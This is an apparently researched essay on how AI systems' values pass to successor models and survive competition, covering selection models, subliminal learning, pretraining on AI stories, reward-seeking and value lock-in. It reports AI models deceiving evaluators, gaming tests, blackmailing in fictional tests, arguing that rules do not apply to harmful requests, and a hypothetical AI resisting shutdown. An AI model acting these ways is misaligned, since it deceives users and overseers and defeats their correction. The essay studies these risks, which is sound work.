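In the simulated market, each new agent was a reworded version of an older one. An AI system that designs its own successor could make much larger changes in a single step. Harris observes that AI systems already play a substantial and growing role in designing the next generation. They also help with research on the subject. Harris used ChatGPT to help with the paper's proofs, and Pilgrim and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to write code for their pilot experiment.

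Each program m in Harris's model has a fitness f(m), the computing power that people give to its descendants, and a probability Q(n, m) of designing the program n as its successor. If the population contains an amount y(m) of each program, the amount of program n in the next generation is:

sum over all m of Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m)

The total population therefore grows in each generation by a factor equal to its average fitness.

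Harris measures a program's long-run success by the growth of its whole line of descendants. If Z(s) is the amount of descendants that one unit of the program has after s generations, its lineage exponent is:

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

A lineage's exponent is the geometric mean of its growth factors per generation. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. In some lineages this mean never settles, so Harris uses the highest and lowest values it keeps returning to.

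A program can have higher fitness than a rival early on and still found a lineage that the rival's later overtakes. Suppose lineages A and B start at the same size. A always has fitness 2, while B has fitness 1 for ten generations and 3 from then on. After ten generations A is 1,024 times as large as B, but the ratio of B's size to A's then grows by half each generation, and B overtakes A in generation 28.

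Biology has a related effect, which Harris calls the "survival of the flattest". Organisms on a tall, narrow fitness peak may lose out to those on a lower but broader one, because mutation makes more of the first group's offspring unfit. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this. An AI system that performs very well but often designs poor successors could likewise lose to a weaker system that reliably designs good ones.

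Under Harris's takeover criterion, if a population consists of two groups, S and T, and S has the higher exponent, then S's share approaches 100 percent. To prove this, Harris picks two numbers a and b between the exponents, with a smaller than b. After enough generations, T is smaller than a^t and S is larger than b^t, so T's share is at most a^t / (a^t + b^t), which shrinks towards zero.

The criterion doesn't depend on starting shares. If T starts with a million times as much computing power as S, T is a million times larger in every generation than if it had started with the same amount as S. But the exponent is calculated from the t-th root of a lineage's size after t generations, and the t-th root of a million approaches 1 as t grows. The head start therefore affects how long the takeover takes, but not which lineage wins. Starting shares can matter permanently when the exponents are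 equal. For example, two lineages with the same fitness in every generation keep their original proportions forever.

### What a founder makes reachable

A descendant can't have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor. All of the descendant's descendants are also the ancestor's, so the ancestor's line must grow at least as fast in the long run. The exponent can fall along a line of descent if programs design poor successors.

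Harris illustrates this with a simple tree. The first program has fitness 1 and is equally likely to design a successor with fitness 0.5 or one with fitness 1.5. Each later step raises or lowers fitness by half as much as the step before. Descendants of the weaker successor can approach fitness 1 but never reach it, while descendants of the stronger one can approach 2. If people had copied only the weaker successor, competition among its descendants would have been just as intense, but their fitness would have stayed below 1.

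The choice of founder can therefore have a permanent effect even when starting shares don't. Harris treats several founders as the children of an imaginary common ancestor, so the maximum reachable fitness is that of the founder whose lineage can reach the highest fitness. Adding a founder can raise this maximum but can't lower it, and removing one lowers it only if no other founder's lineage could reach the same fitness. The choice should matter most when there are very few founders, or when all of them have the same limitation.

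Programs in the model can't return to an earlier design, so a population may lose its best design if the successors are worse. Convergence on the highest reachable fitness therefore requires what Harris calls locking, in addition to a ceiling on fitness. Every program must have at least some fixed probability of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and every program has at least a 10 percent chance of producing a locked copy. The locked programs with fitness above 1.9 take over because all other programs grow more slowly. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less grow by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Unlocked programs with higher fitness lose at least 10 percent of their offspring to that locked group, so they grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. The same reasoning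 works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2.

The population then consists almost entirely of programs that copy themselves unchanged, so traits that have no effect on fitness would stop changing too. The fittest reachable designs would keep whatever values they had when they began copying themselves unchanged. A weaker condition, that each program has a minimum chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, doesn't guarantee this result, and the population's average fitness can then rise and fall forever.

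Harris's result on deception assumes that fitness is the sum of real capability and the ability to deceive human evaluators, and that programs inherit the two independently. Under locking and a ceiling on fitness, the total can reach its maximum only if both parts do, so the population becomes as capable and as deceptive as possible.

Deception can also decide which founder's lineage wins. Suppose one founder's descendants can gain 10 units of fitness from capability and none from deception, while another's can gain 9 from capability and 3 from deception. The second lineage takes over because its total gain is 12 rather than 10, even though its members are less capable. Starting with an honest founder would therefore give little protection if people also copied the second founder. Even on its own, an honest founder protects the population only if none of its descendants can ever become deceptive,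 because in the model any design with a nonzero chance of being produced counts as reachable.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests instead of human judgement. This could remove the reward for deceiving people, although programs might still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. High average fitness also does not ensure safety if one bad program can cause a catastrophe.

The model overstates how certain the long-run outcome is. It tracks shares of a population and ignores chance events affecting individual systems, so a successor with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing makes up a small but nonzero share of the next generation. Among a few thousand real AI systems, such a successor might never appear. The programs in the model also can't communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs in response to competitors.

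Harris's most important simplification for founder effects is that lineages can't merge or reuse parts of one another's code, although real developers do both. If descendants of the weaker program in Harris's tree could copy the stronger line's designs, they could exceed their ceiling. So a founder's limits are most likely to last where other lineages offer no better designs, or where developers have no reason to copy them.

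## How values pass from one AI model to the next

Developers copy abilities that customers pay for, but they may ignore a rival's values, or copy them without noticing. A model's values here are its stable behavioral tendencies, such as telling users the truth or refusing to help with a crime. Values can reach later models through shared weights, training on an earlier model's outputs, public writing about AI, notes that agents leave for other agents, and the developer's model spec (a written statement of how its models should behave). A founder's values can last only if at least one of these routes preserves them fairly well.

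### Shared weights

When developers copy a model and train it further, its values can weaken even if the new training has nothing to do with them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a test on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Both had learned a desired behaviour from examples, and one had first been trained on documents explaining it. After more training on harmless, unrelated material, the behaviour faded in both versions, though less in the one trained on the documents.

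Training that rewards the opposite behaviour does more damage. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game a test, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. They then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to highly graded attempts across many tasks. Their grader rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as maths problems.

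Without the constitution, the model's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. Models with the constitution reached 60 percent in the same time and had matched the first model's rate by step 120. The rate rose about as slowly in a version that had learned every rule except the one against harm, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

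The other parts of the constitution weakened to different degrees. The models hardly lied more than before on an honesty test, but their preference for America often weakened, although the new training didn't reward that. They also kept referring to their rules while breaking them. In 92 percent of the harmful answers, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure was 34 percent for the model without the constitution. Asking a model about its rules may therefore make its values seem better preserved than they are.

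### Training on an earlier model's outputs

Companies often run an existing model on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful attempts, and train the next model on them. They select these attempts for correctness, but the attempts may also carry other traits, as a successful genome carries hitchhiking mutations.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can acquire another model's preference from text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers preferred owls too. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through problems, but it occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the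 same base model.

Blank and colleagues explain why a shared base model matters. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar shift. If the student is a copy of the same model, the shift also makes it favour the animal. Another model represents the animal differently, so imitating the numbers has little effect on its preferences. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

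The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on details of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model instead of all its weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Before training, one student mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it mentioned them in 50 percent of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt.

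Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data. The students learned from numbers generated by a biased teacher, and the control students from numbers generated by an unbiased model. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference for the animal than every control, and how many percentage points the preference typically added to the probability of naming it.

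| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

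Transfer between different models is easier when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Developers increasingly use this method, and it passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tried. Much of this signal was fairly easy to see, because the probabilities included those for animal names. When the researchers excluded animal names from training, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

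Some models also pass on preferences better than they acquire them. The smallest Pythia model in these tests transmitted its preference to every larger one up to 18 times its size, but acquired little from any of them. A lineage's influence on its successors may therefore depend on how well its models pass on preferences, as well as on how many other developers train on their outputs.

These findings cover preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models. They suggest that a company could pass on values unintentionally if it builds each model on the last. A company that trains on a rival's text would probably pick up much less through hidden signals, but it could still pick up whatever the text expresses openly.

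### What people write about AI

A new model also learns about earlier ones from the public text in its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of writing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects behaviour by training four models from scratch on 500 billion tokens each and varying only the material about AI. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one, the choice was whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself.

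A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text reduced this to 31 percent. Adding stories and articles about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 percent, while adding ones about well-behaved AI cut it to 9 percent. The added texts covered the same scenarios as the questions, but those about well-behaved AI also helped on questions from other sources, where the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

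Some of the difference survived later training. After all four models were trained to be helpful and safe, the model given good examples still chose badly in 9 percent of cases when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. But the model that had read extra stories about bad AI now also behaved better than the ordinary model, so early text clearly can have lasting effects, though not always the expected ones.

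The effect seems weaker in more capable models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test in which a model similar to o4-mini was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents before extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Whether the documents described good or bad AI still made some difference on the original questions. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the two versions usually behaved about equally well, and the version trained on documents about bad AI did better on one broad test of concern for people's welfare.

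Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had more success training a Claude model on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. This reduced the model's blackmail rate in a fictional test from 65 to 19 percent. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

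Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that much less of what a model learned from documents persisted when later examples contradicted them. They trained the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first reduced this to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

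These results suggest that later training largely determines whether an early value survives. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded behaviour that agreed with what their model had read, OpenAI trained for abilities without regard to values, and Baines and colleagues included examples that went against the charter. Public opinion about an earlier model could therefore influence its successors, but a developer who disliked the influence could probably remove most of it. Stray news stories would also influence a model less than millions of tokens written on one theme.

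### Notes from one agent to another

Agents often save notes on what they have learned to help later agents do the same work. These notes can pass on attitudes without any training. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a 2026 study, ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent summarised a technical document as a member of a fictional team of four. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly, and the rest had to revise adequate work five or six times without being told what was wrong. The experiment also varied their pay, how polite their manager was and whether poor performers faced replacement.

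Afterwards, the agents answered questions about politics and society. Those that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy and agreed more strongly that society needed radical restructuring. The shift was about 2 to 5 percent of the seven-point scale, though for Claude it was 0.6 standard deviations. Pay and the manager's manners had no large effect.

In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a short note for a future copy of themselves. The notes described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics. New agents then read the notes before doing the easy version of the task. Those given notes from overworked agents expressed attitudes similar to their predecessors', even though they had not been overworked themselves.

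The study measured stated opinions, which may reflect a role the models adopted to fit the situation. Some agents wrote that they might be in a test. The study also followed the notes for only one handover. If each handover preserved half the shift, about 3 percent would remain after five. Notes could still matter a great deal where thousands of agents share a file, because few people read such files. But anyone who finds an unwanted attitude in one can delete it.

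### The model spec and four kinds of inertia

A developer can also give a new model the same values as the last one by training both to follow the same document, even if the models share no weights. Anthropic's competitors can use its document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), because the licence lets anyone reuse it without asking permission.

The same document can produce different values depending on how the developer uses it in training. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation to misbehave, but this only reduced how often it misbehaved in similar tests from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for resisting reduced the rate to about 3 percent. But giving reasons doesn't necessarily help a value persist when later rewards oppose it. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on constitutions with and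 without reasons, and opposing rewards weakened the values of both groups to a similar extent.

The two best-known specs for AI behaviour are provisional. OpenAI writes its spec for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to Claude's constitution. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that current behaviour may persist anyway because of four kinds of inertia.

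Direct inertia is the transfer of behaviour through training data without anyone choosing it. It can happen when a model is trained on an earlier model's outputs or on public text about AI. Forethought expects it to be weak for specific behaviours that people notice easily, because developers can write training examples to counter them. General attitudes, such as how far a model trusts its own moral judgment, may be much harder to correct.

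Institutional inertia comes from the work a company must do to change its spec. Lawyers, engineers and managers have to agree again, and training methods may be tailored to the old spec. Staff also know how the current spec fails, because models have followed it in billions of conversations, while a new one could fail in unexpected ways. If AI progress became very rapid, overworked staff might keep the old spec because they had more urgent decisions to make.

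AI assistance might make rewriting a spec much easier, which would weaken institutional inertia. Forethought doubts this, because nobody has a clear way to measure whether one spec is better than another, and staff who suspected an AI of having bad values would be unlikely to let it choose its successor's values. Even with institutional inertia, small changes add up. If each new version replaced 5 percent of the rules at random, only 36 percent of the original rules would remain after 20 versions.

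Users and developers create a third kind of inertia by getting used to a model. OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o because many people were attached to its manner. Businesses write software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests, and they would have to add their own filters if it stopped refusing. This inertia protects behaviour only in tasks that people already give to AI. How an agent should bargain with a stranger, for example, is still largely undecided.

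Norm-setting inertia arises when the public knows how models behave and expects that behaviour to continue. If people are used to models that treat politicians impartially, a company that makes one loyal to the government will attract protest. Forethought thinks this inertia would weaken if many more companies trained leading models and the models' behaviour became more varied.

Only direct inertia can pass a value on without people choosing or demanding it. The other three mechanisms mostly give companies reasons to choose the same behaviour again, and they favour visible behaviour. So a company may keep a promise of honesty in its spec for years while its training methods gradually make its models less honest.

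### Selection and imperfect copying

A population's average values can change because some models leave more descendants than others, or because descendants differ from their parents. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two effects. Let z be a parent's value on some scale, w the number of descendants it leaves, and d the average difference between those descendants and the parent. The change in the population's average is then:

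change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w + average of (w × d) / average w

Cov(w, z) is positive if parents with higher values of z tend to leave more descendants, so the first term measures selection. The second term measures imperfect transmission.

Suppose one model has an honesty score of 0.8 and leaves one descendant, while another scores 0.4 and leaves three. The parents' average is 0.6. If all descendants inherit their parent's score exactly, the new average is (0.8 + 3 × 0.4) / 4, or 0.5, so selection has lowered the average by 0.1. If developers then retrain the less honest model's three descendants and raise their scores to 0.6, the average rises by 0.15 to 0.65, even though the less honest model left more descendants.

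In 2026 a researcher measured similar quantities in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, that trained on their own answers. The models first learned either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge picked two, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the strength of the value on a scale from 0 to 1.

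A model's next score was usually close to the average score of the answers the judge had kept. Over 340 rounds, predictions based on that average were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for predictions of no change. The difference between the average score of the kept answers and that of all the answers was roughly the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by their correlation with the judge's preferences. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, the two kept answers would score about 0.15 higher on average than all six.

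Measurements from the first round predicted a model's final value with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. Most of the change happened early. But the judge mattered more than the model's starting value. Replacing the judge with one that favored caution reversed a run that had almost reached the top of the risk scale.

A value could also stop changing when all six answers expressed it equally, because the judge then couldn't select for more or less of it. Adding answers from the original model restored some variety and allowed the value to change again. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the value rose in some and fell in others. These were short runs with small models, and the researcher tried each of the two interventions only once, but they show how a judge's preferences, a lack of variety and early chance differences can each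 influence which value a lineage ends up with.

### Training that favours pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning is a form of selection, and it may favour reward-seeking in almost any lineage. A model is reward-seeking if it acts in whatever way it expects the grader to reward. This is hard to detect because graders often reward what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that if a model starts writing code in a style it has learned graders prefer, it may have concluded that users like that style too.

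Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two motives by training models on documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded, so continued training made the model more reward-seeking, whatever its motives were at first.

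*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explain why varied training might favour reward-seeking even if it is rare at first. Suppose training consists of 1,000 steps, and each step makes any strategy that earns a reward 1 percent more common. If all the steps use one kind of task, a habit suited to that task grows as fast as reward-seeking and keeps its initial lead. If the steps are divided equally among ten kinds of task, each specialised habit grows for only 100 steps, while reward-seeking grows for all 1,000. The ratio of reward-seeking to each habit is then about 7,700 times what it was at the start.

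Developers want varied training because it makes models more capable. They may therefore end up weakening a founder's particular habits as a side effect.

When several strategies earn equal rewards, a model's starting tendencies can affect which one it ends up using. The research group Geodesic describes this rich-get-richer dynamic in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. If a model initially uses one strategy nine times as often as another, training has nine times as many chances to strengthen it. The less common strategy may disappear before it has been tried much. Documents that make honesty more common before reinforcement learning begins could give honesty this kind of advantage, but only if honest answers earn about as much reward as dishonest ones.

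According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking belongs to a family of motives that reinforcement learning favours equally, and good motives can do almost as well. Developers can help good motives with inoculation prompting, in which they tell a model during training that an unwanted shortcut is acceptable in that setting. The model can then take the shortcut without learning to cheat more generally.

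### Which values are cheap to keep

A model can act on some values and still earn high rewards and win customers. A coding agent loses almost nothing by being courteous, or by refusing to help build a bomb, since coding tasks rarely involve bombs. Admitting that a program doesn't work puts a model at a disadvantage if the grader only counts passed tests, because a competing model may cheat on the tests and get a higher score. If the grader detects cheating, this honesty is much less of a disadvantage.

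The shipping charter study shows that price can affect whether a model acts on a value that later training has weakened. The model that had practised only on neutral examples followed the charter even when the approved crew was much more expensive than the cheapest one. After the 164 examples that favoured profit, it followed the charter less often as the price difference grew. A weakened value might therefore go unnoticed in tests where acting on it requires little sacrifice.

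Teaching a model a value can also make it less capable. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about good AI behaviour reduced average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. That could put a company at a disadvantage in a close race, but the researchers had not tuned their mixture of documents, and OpenAI found no significant loss of ability in its larger model.

### Inheritance or the same choice again

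Similar values in successive models don't prove that the later ones inherited them. Suppose selection lowers a lineage's honesty score by 0.1 each generation, and developers then close half the gap between the new score and a target of 0.9. The lineage settles at 0.8 whether it started at 0.9 or at 0.3, and after five generations the two cases differ by less than 0.02. If the developers lower their target to 0.5, the lineage settles at 0.4 instead. In the long run, the developers' target affects the lineage's values far more than the first model's values do.

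Recent models fit this picture better than simple inheritance, because both Anthropic and OpenAI changed their models' behaviour within a generation or two. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in tests with fictional scenarios. Anthropic then changed its training, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did so in the same kind of test. OpenAI reports that scores for a set of beneficial traits rose substantially from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Thinking that August and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026.

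Inheritance may still have contributed, because earlier models help to train later ones. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for people facing ethical dilemmas and then revised it to fit the constitution. Training on the revised advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent after training on the unrevised advice. The team chose Sonnet 4 partly because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave. People had set the constitution as the target, but Sonnet 4 interpreted it, and the models trained on its advice may have inherited that interpretation.

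Biologists separate inheritance from upbringing by moving chicks between nests. Developers could run a similar test by training two successors on the same spec, one with lessons written by the previous model and the other with lessons written by an unrelated model. Any lasting difference in values would show how much the choice of teacher contributes. If the difference were small, a single new spec could replace a company's chosen values within a generation or two of models, so a company that wanted its values to last would have to protect the process by which it chooses them.

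## Whether values can be kept out of competition

A company can protect how it chooses its models' values and still see those values disappear if models that hold them attract fewer customers and get less computing power. But values may not affect success much, because a sufficiently capable agent could do whatever its most competitive rival would do and later use the resources it gains for its own goal.

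In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano named this idea after a proof about games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could place a mark anywhere and then use the same method. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such method.

Christiano makes a looser assumption about AI. He assumes that if an AI with unwanted goals could gain influence over the long-term future in some way, people with similar resources and their own AI systems could do the same and gain about as much.

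Suppose one agent wants to protect forests and another wants to build giant statues. The forest agent starts with 70 percent of their combined resources. Both run data centres, reinvest everything they earn and grow by 10 percent per period. After 50 periods, each is about 117 times its original size, and the forest agent still has 70 percent of the total. If they then stop competing and spend what they have on their goals, forests get 70 percent of the money. Selection never favoured either goal, because the two agents behaved identically until the end.

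The argument works best for goals that can be postponed. An agent that wants to protect a forest would have less to reinvest if it paid for guards in every period, but if it put off the expense, the forest might be destroyed in the meantime.

### The cost of faithful successors

Agents that compete for long enough will replace themselves with better designs, and a new design may not share the old one's goal. Suppose the forest agent checks its successors so thoroughly that none ever changes its goal, but the checks reduce the agent's growth factor by 1 percent per period. The statue agent skips the checks and grows at the full rate, but 2 percent of its line switches to some other goal each period. The descendants that switch also skip the checks.

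| Goal | Share at the start | After 100 periods | After 500 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 70% | 46% | 1.5% |
| Statues | 30% | 7% | 0.004% |
| Anything else | 0% | 47% | 98.5% |

Skipping the checks was a bad choice for anyone who wanted statues, because that goal disappears even faster than the other. Yet nearly all the resources end up with descendants of the agent that skipped the checks. An agent that wants its descendants to be powerful, whatever they want, has no reason to check their goals because it loses nothing when those goals change, so selection would favour that attitude.

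This is an example of value/competition coupling, in which an agent's values affect how well it competes. The forest agent can't copy a rival's indifference to its successors' goals without giving up on forests, so a defender of strategy-stealing can't just answer that a farsighted forest agent would notice the problem and copy its rival.

The outcome depends heavily on how much the checks slow growth. If they reduced growth by only 0.01 percent per period, the forest agent would still have 69 percent of the resources after 500 periods.

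Checks would take very few resources if an AI system kept its goals in a separate component that it could copy unchanged into every successor. Today's language models have no such component, since their values and abilities depend on the same weights. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt that future systems will have one. Even if a highly capable mind could in principle have any goal, competition could still affect which values spread, because minds with some goals may find it much easier to produce successors.

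An agent that doesn't trust its copies has to test them, and it may also make fewer of them or avoid experiences that could change it. Governments took a similar risk when they founded colonies, and some colonies did break away. But a few became so powerful that they spread the parent country's language and customs further than it could have done alone. The most powerful societies today are not the ones that police their members' beliefs most strictly. This is weak evidence that strict control is a disadvantage, since those societies differ in many other ways.

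The best level of caution probably depends on how many resources are still unclaimed. While companies are adding computing power quickly, an agent that takes a week to run checks may lose most of the new capacity to others. Once every chip has an owner, agents can on average only replace themselves, and a disloyal copy is harder to make up for. A new kind of AI design may have the same effect as unclaimed resources, because it could bring large gains before anyone knows how to test it. Faithful copying may therefore be the greatest disadvantage during rapid progress, when people are still choosing the starting conditions.

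### Strategies that some agents can't use

Christiano was not certain the assumption would hold. If people can build highly capable AI but can't make it pursue their goals, they can't copy a strategy that depends on such AI. People may also care less about the distant future than some AI systems do, and so invest less in it. Christiano thought this might give those systems a one-time advantage. Some people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because doing so seemed wise at the time.

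A one-time loss does much less damage than a recurring one. If the forest agent lost half its resources in a single accident, its share would fall from 70 to 54 percent and then stay there.

In the comments under Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai argued that people misjudge how to reach their goals, so an AI that defers to them will act on their mistakes, while a rival AI that answers to nobody won't. Christiano replied that people could give broad instructions, such as to make money and keep them in control of the resulting company. The AI would then use everything it knew about which resources were worth having.

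Dai worried that such an AI might decide that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and then resist the user's attempts to switch it off. Christiano answered that "staying in control" must also be understood as the user would understand it on reflection. That definition is reasonable, but it relies on the AI to judge what the user would think. An AI that interprets its instructions more freely can compete better, but it may also be harder for people to correct.

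Even a perfectly obedient AI could be at a disadvantage because of what its owners value. The owners may refuse to lie or to make others suffer, while a competitor does both. They may have to protect human bodies, which are easier to damage than backed-up software. People may also be easier to persuade of some values than of others.

Caring about the result of a conflict can be a weakness too. Suppose agent A values its own victory at 3, agent B's victory at 2 and the destruction of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, wait or attack. An attack has a 60 percent chance of victory and a 40 percent chance of destroying both agents. If A waits, B has the same options. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning.

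B will attack if it gets the chance, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and waiting is worth only 1.5. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from waiting and 1.8 from attacking first. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both sides have the same weapons and odds, and B wins because it doesn't mind mutual destruction.

Agreements can prevent some of these losses. Two agents in an arms race would both rather spend less on weapons, so each gains from a treaty that the other keeps. But an agent that wants only to expand has no reason to slow down. It might burn most of a galaxy's energy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner, which would be a waste to a rival that wants the energy for something else. Someone would have to prevent such an agent's creation or limit its growth, and a government strong enough to do that everywhere could itself do great harm.

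### Successors worth having

If values continue to affect competitive success, no AI can be relied on to keep one human goal fixed through a long series of redesigns. Different populations may still end up with different values, because competition among agents can have many stable outcomes.

Animals still carry genes and habits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, even though their lineages have been competing ever since. Nobody could have predicted which of those traits would last. Similarly, people who shape the first competitive AI systems may be able to expect some of their influence to survive, even if they can't know which part.

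This suggests aiming instead to create good successors. People would build an AI whose own flourishing they would welcome, even if its goals later changed, rather than one that serves a fixed human goal forever. Parents take a similar attitude when they pass on values and knowledge to children who will face problems nobody can foresee.

Accurate emulations of human brains would be the clearest example, but human-level AI will probably arrive first. Researchers could instead try to copy the parts of the mammalian brain that produce motives such as affection and curiosity. Christiano has suggested simulating the evolution of an alien species and giving control to its members. In any of these approaches, sympathy for beings with other values would be an important trait to look for.

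A good successor doesn't need perfect copies of itself, so it avoids much of the work of checking them. But whatever makes its life worthwhile still has to survive competition. If any mind clever enough to understand itself is conscious, selection can't remove consciousness without making the mind less capable. If consciousness uses resources without adding capability, unconscious competitors may win. Nobody knows which is true, so a developer can't yet be confident of having built a good successor.

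More time would help, and governments could gain it by delaying the most capable systems or by using limited AI systems to find and repair the security holes that dangerous ones would exploit. But a country that delays too long on its own will fall behind and may then have no say in what the successors are like.

### Constitutions that AI systems enforce

The alternative to living with selection is to suspend it. Most proposals for doing so are versions of the three conditions Assadi gives for stopping competitive pressure. The best-developed proposal comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which MacAskill summarises in the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*. The proposal assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

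Suppose a government or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it. It gives that AGI enough power to do so, for example by making every police and military robot obey its rulings. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them. Finally, it reloads the original from time to time to check whether the versions in use have drifted from their original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

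Keeping several digital copies of data can protect it extremely well against accidents. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being damaged in a given year, and engineers compare the copies every year and restore any that differ from the majority. A majority will be damaged about once in 330,000 years with three copies, and about once in 8 trillion years with nine. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, and an attacker who reached all of them could alter them together.

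A stored original could also reveal changes that later versions don't report. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for harmful answers, it kept citing its rules while arguing that they didn't apply. A copy from before that training would have refused many of the same requests, so comparing the two would have exposed the change.

The original has two weaknesses as a judge. It may be much less capable than the systems it inspects, so they might be able to deceive it. It also has to apply old rules to situations its makers never imagined, and restoring it from a perfect copy only ensures that it repeats its mistakes.

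Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Both would have to verify that all police and military AI systems in both countries would obey it, which would require a far better understanding of model weights than anyone has now. MacAskill thinks many countries would want such a treaty because it could spare them a war.

People might also make their own values permanent. With enough control over digital minds or human brains, a believer could choose never to doubt again, or a party member could choose permanent loyalty. If the change included a desire to keep it, they would not want to reverse it. Refusing to learn from new evidence would be a handicap in open competition, so it is most likely to last in people who already have secure power.

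### Entrenched power and strong defences

A dictator with AGI could remove many of the threats that have ended dictatorships. MacAskill imagines Stalin making copies of himself in the 1950s to fill every post in the Politburo, the army and the police. The ruler would never die, and the officials would never plot against him. A later dictator might not even need secret police, because the citizens could be AI systems designed to support the regime.

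People who seize total power are more likely than others to be ruthless or sadistic, so by the time a dictator ended competition, it would already have selected the values that became permanent.

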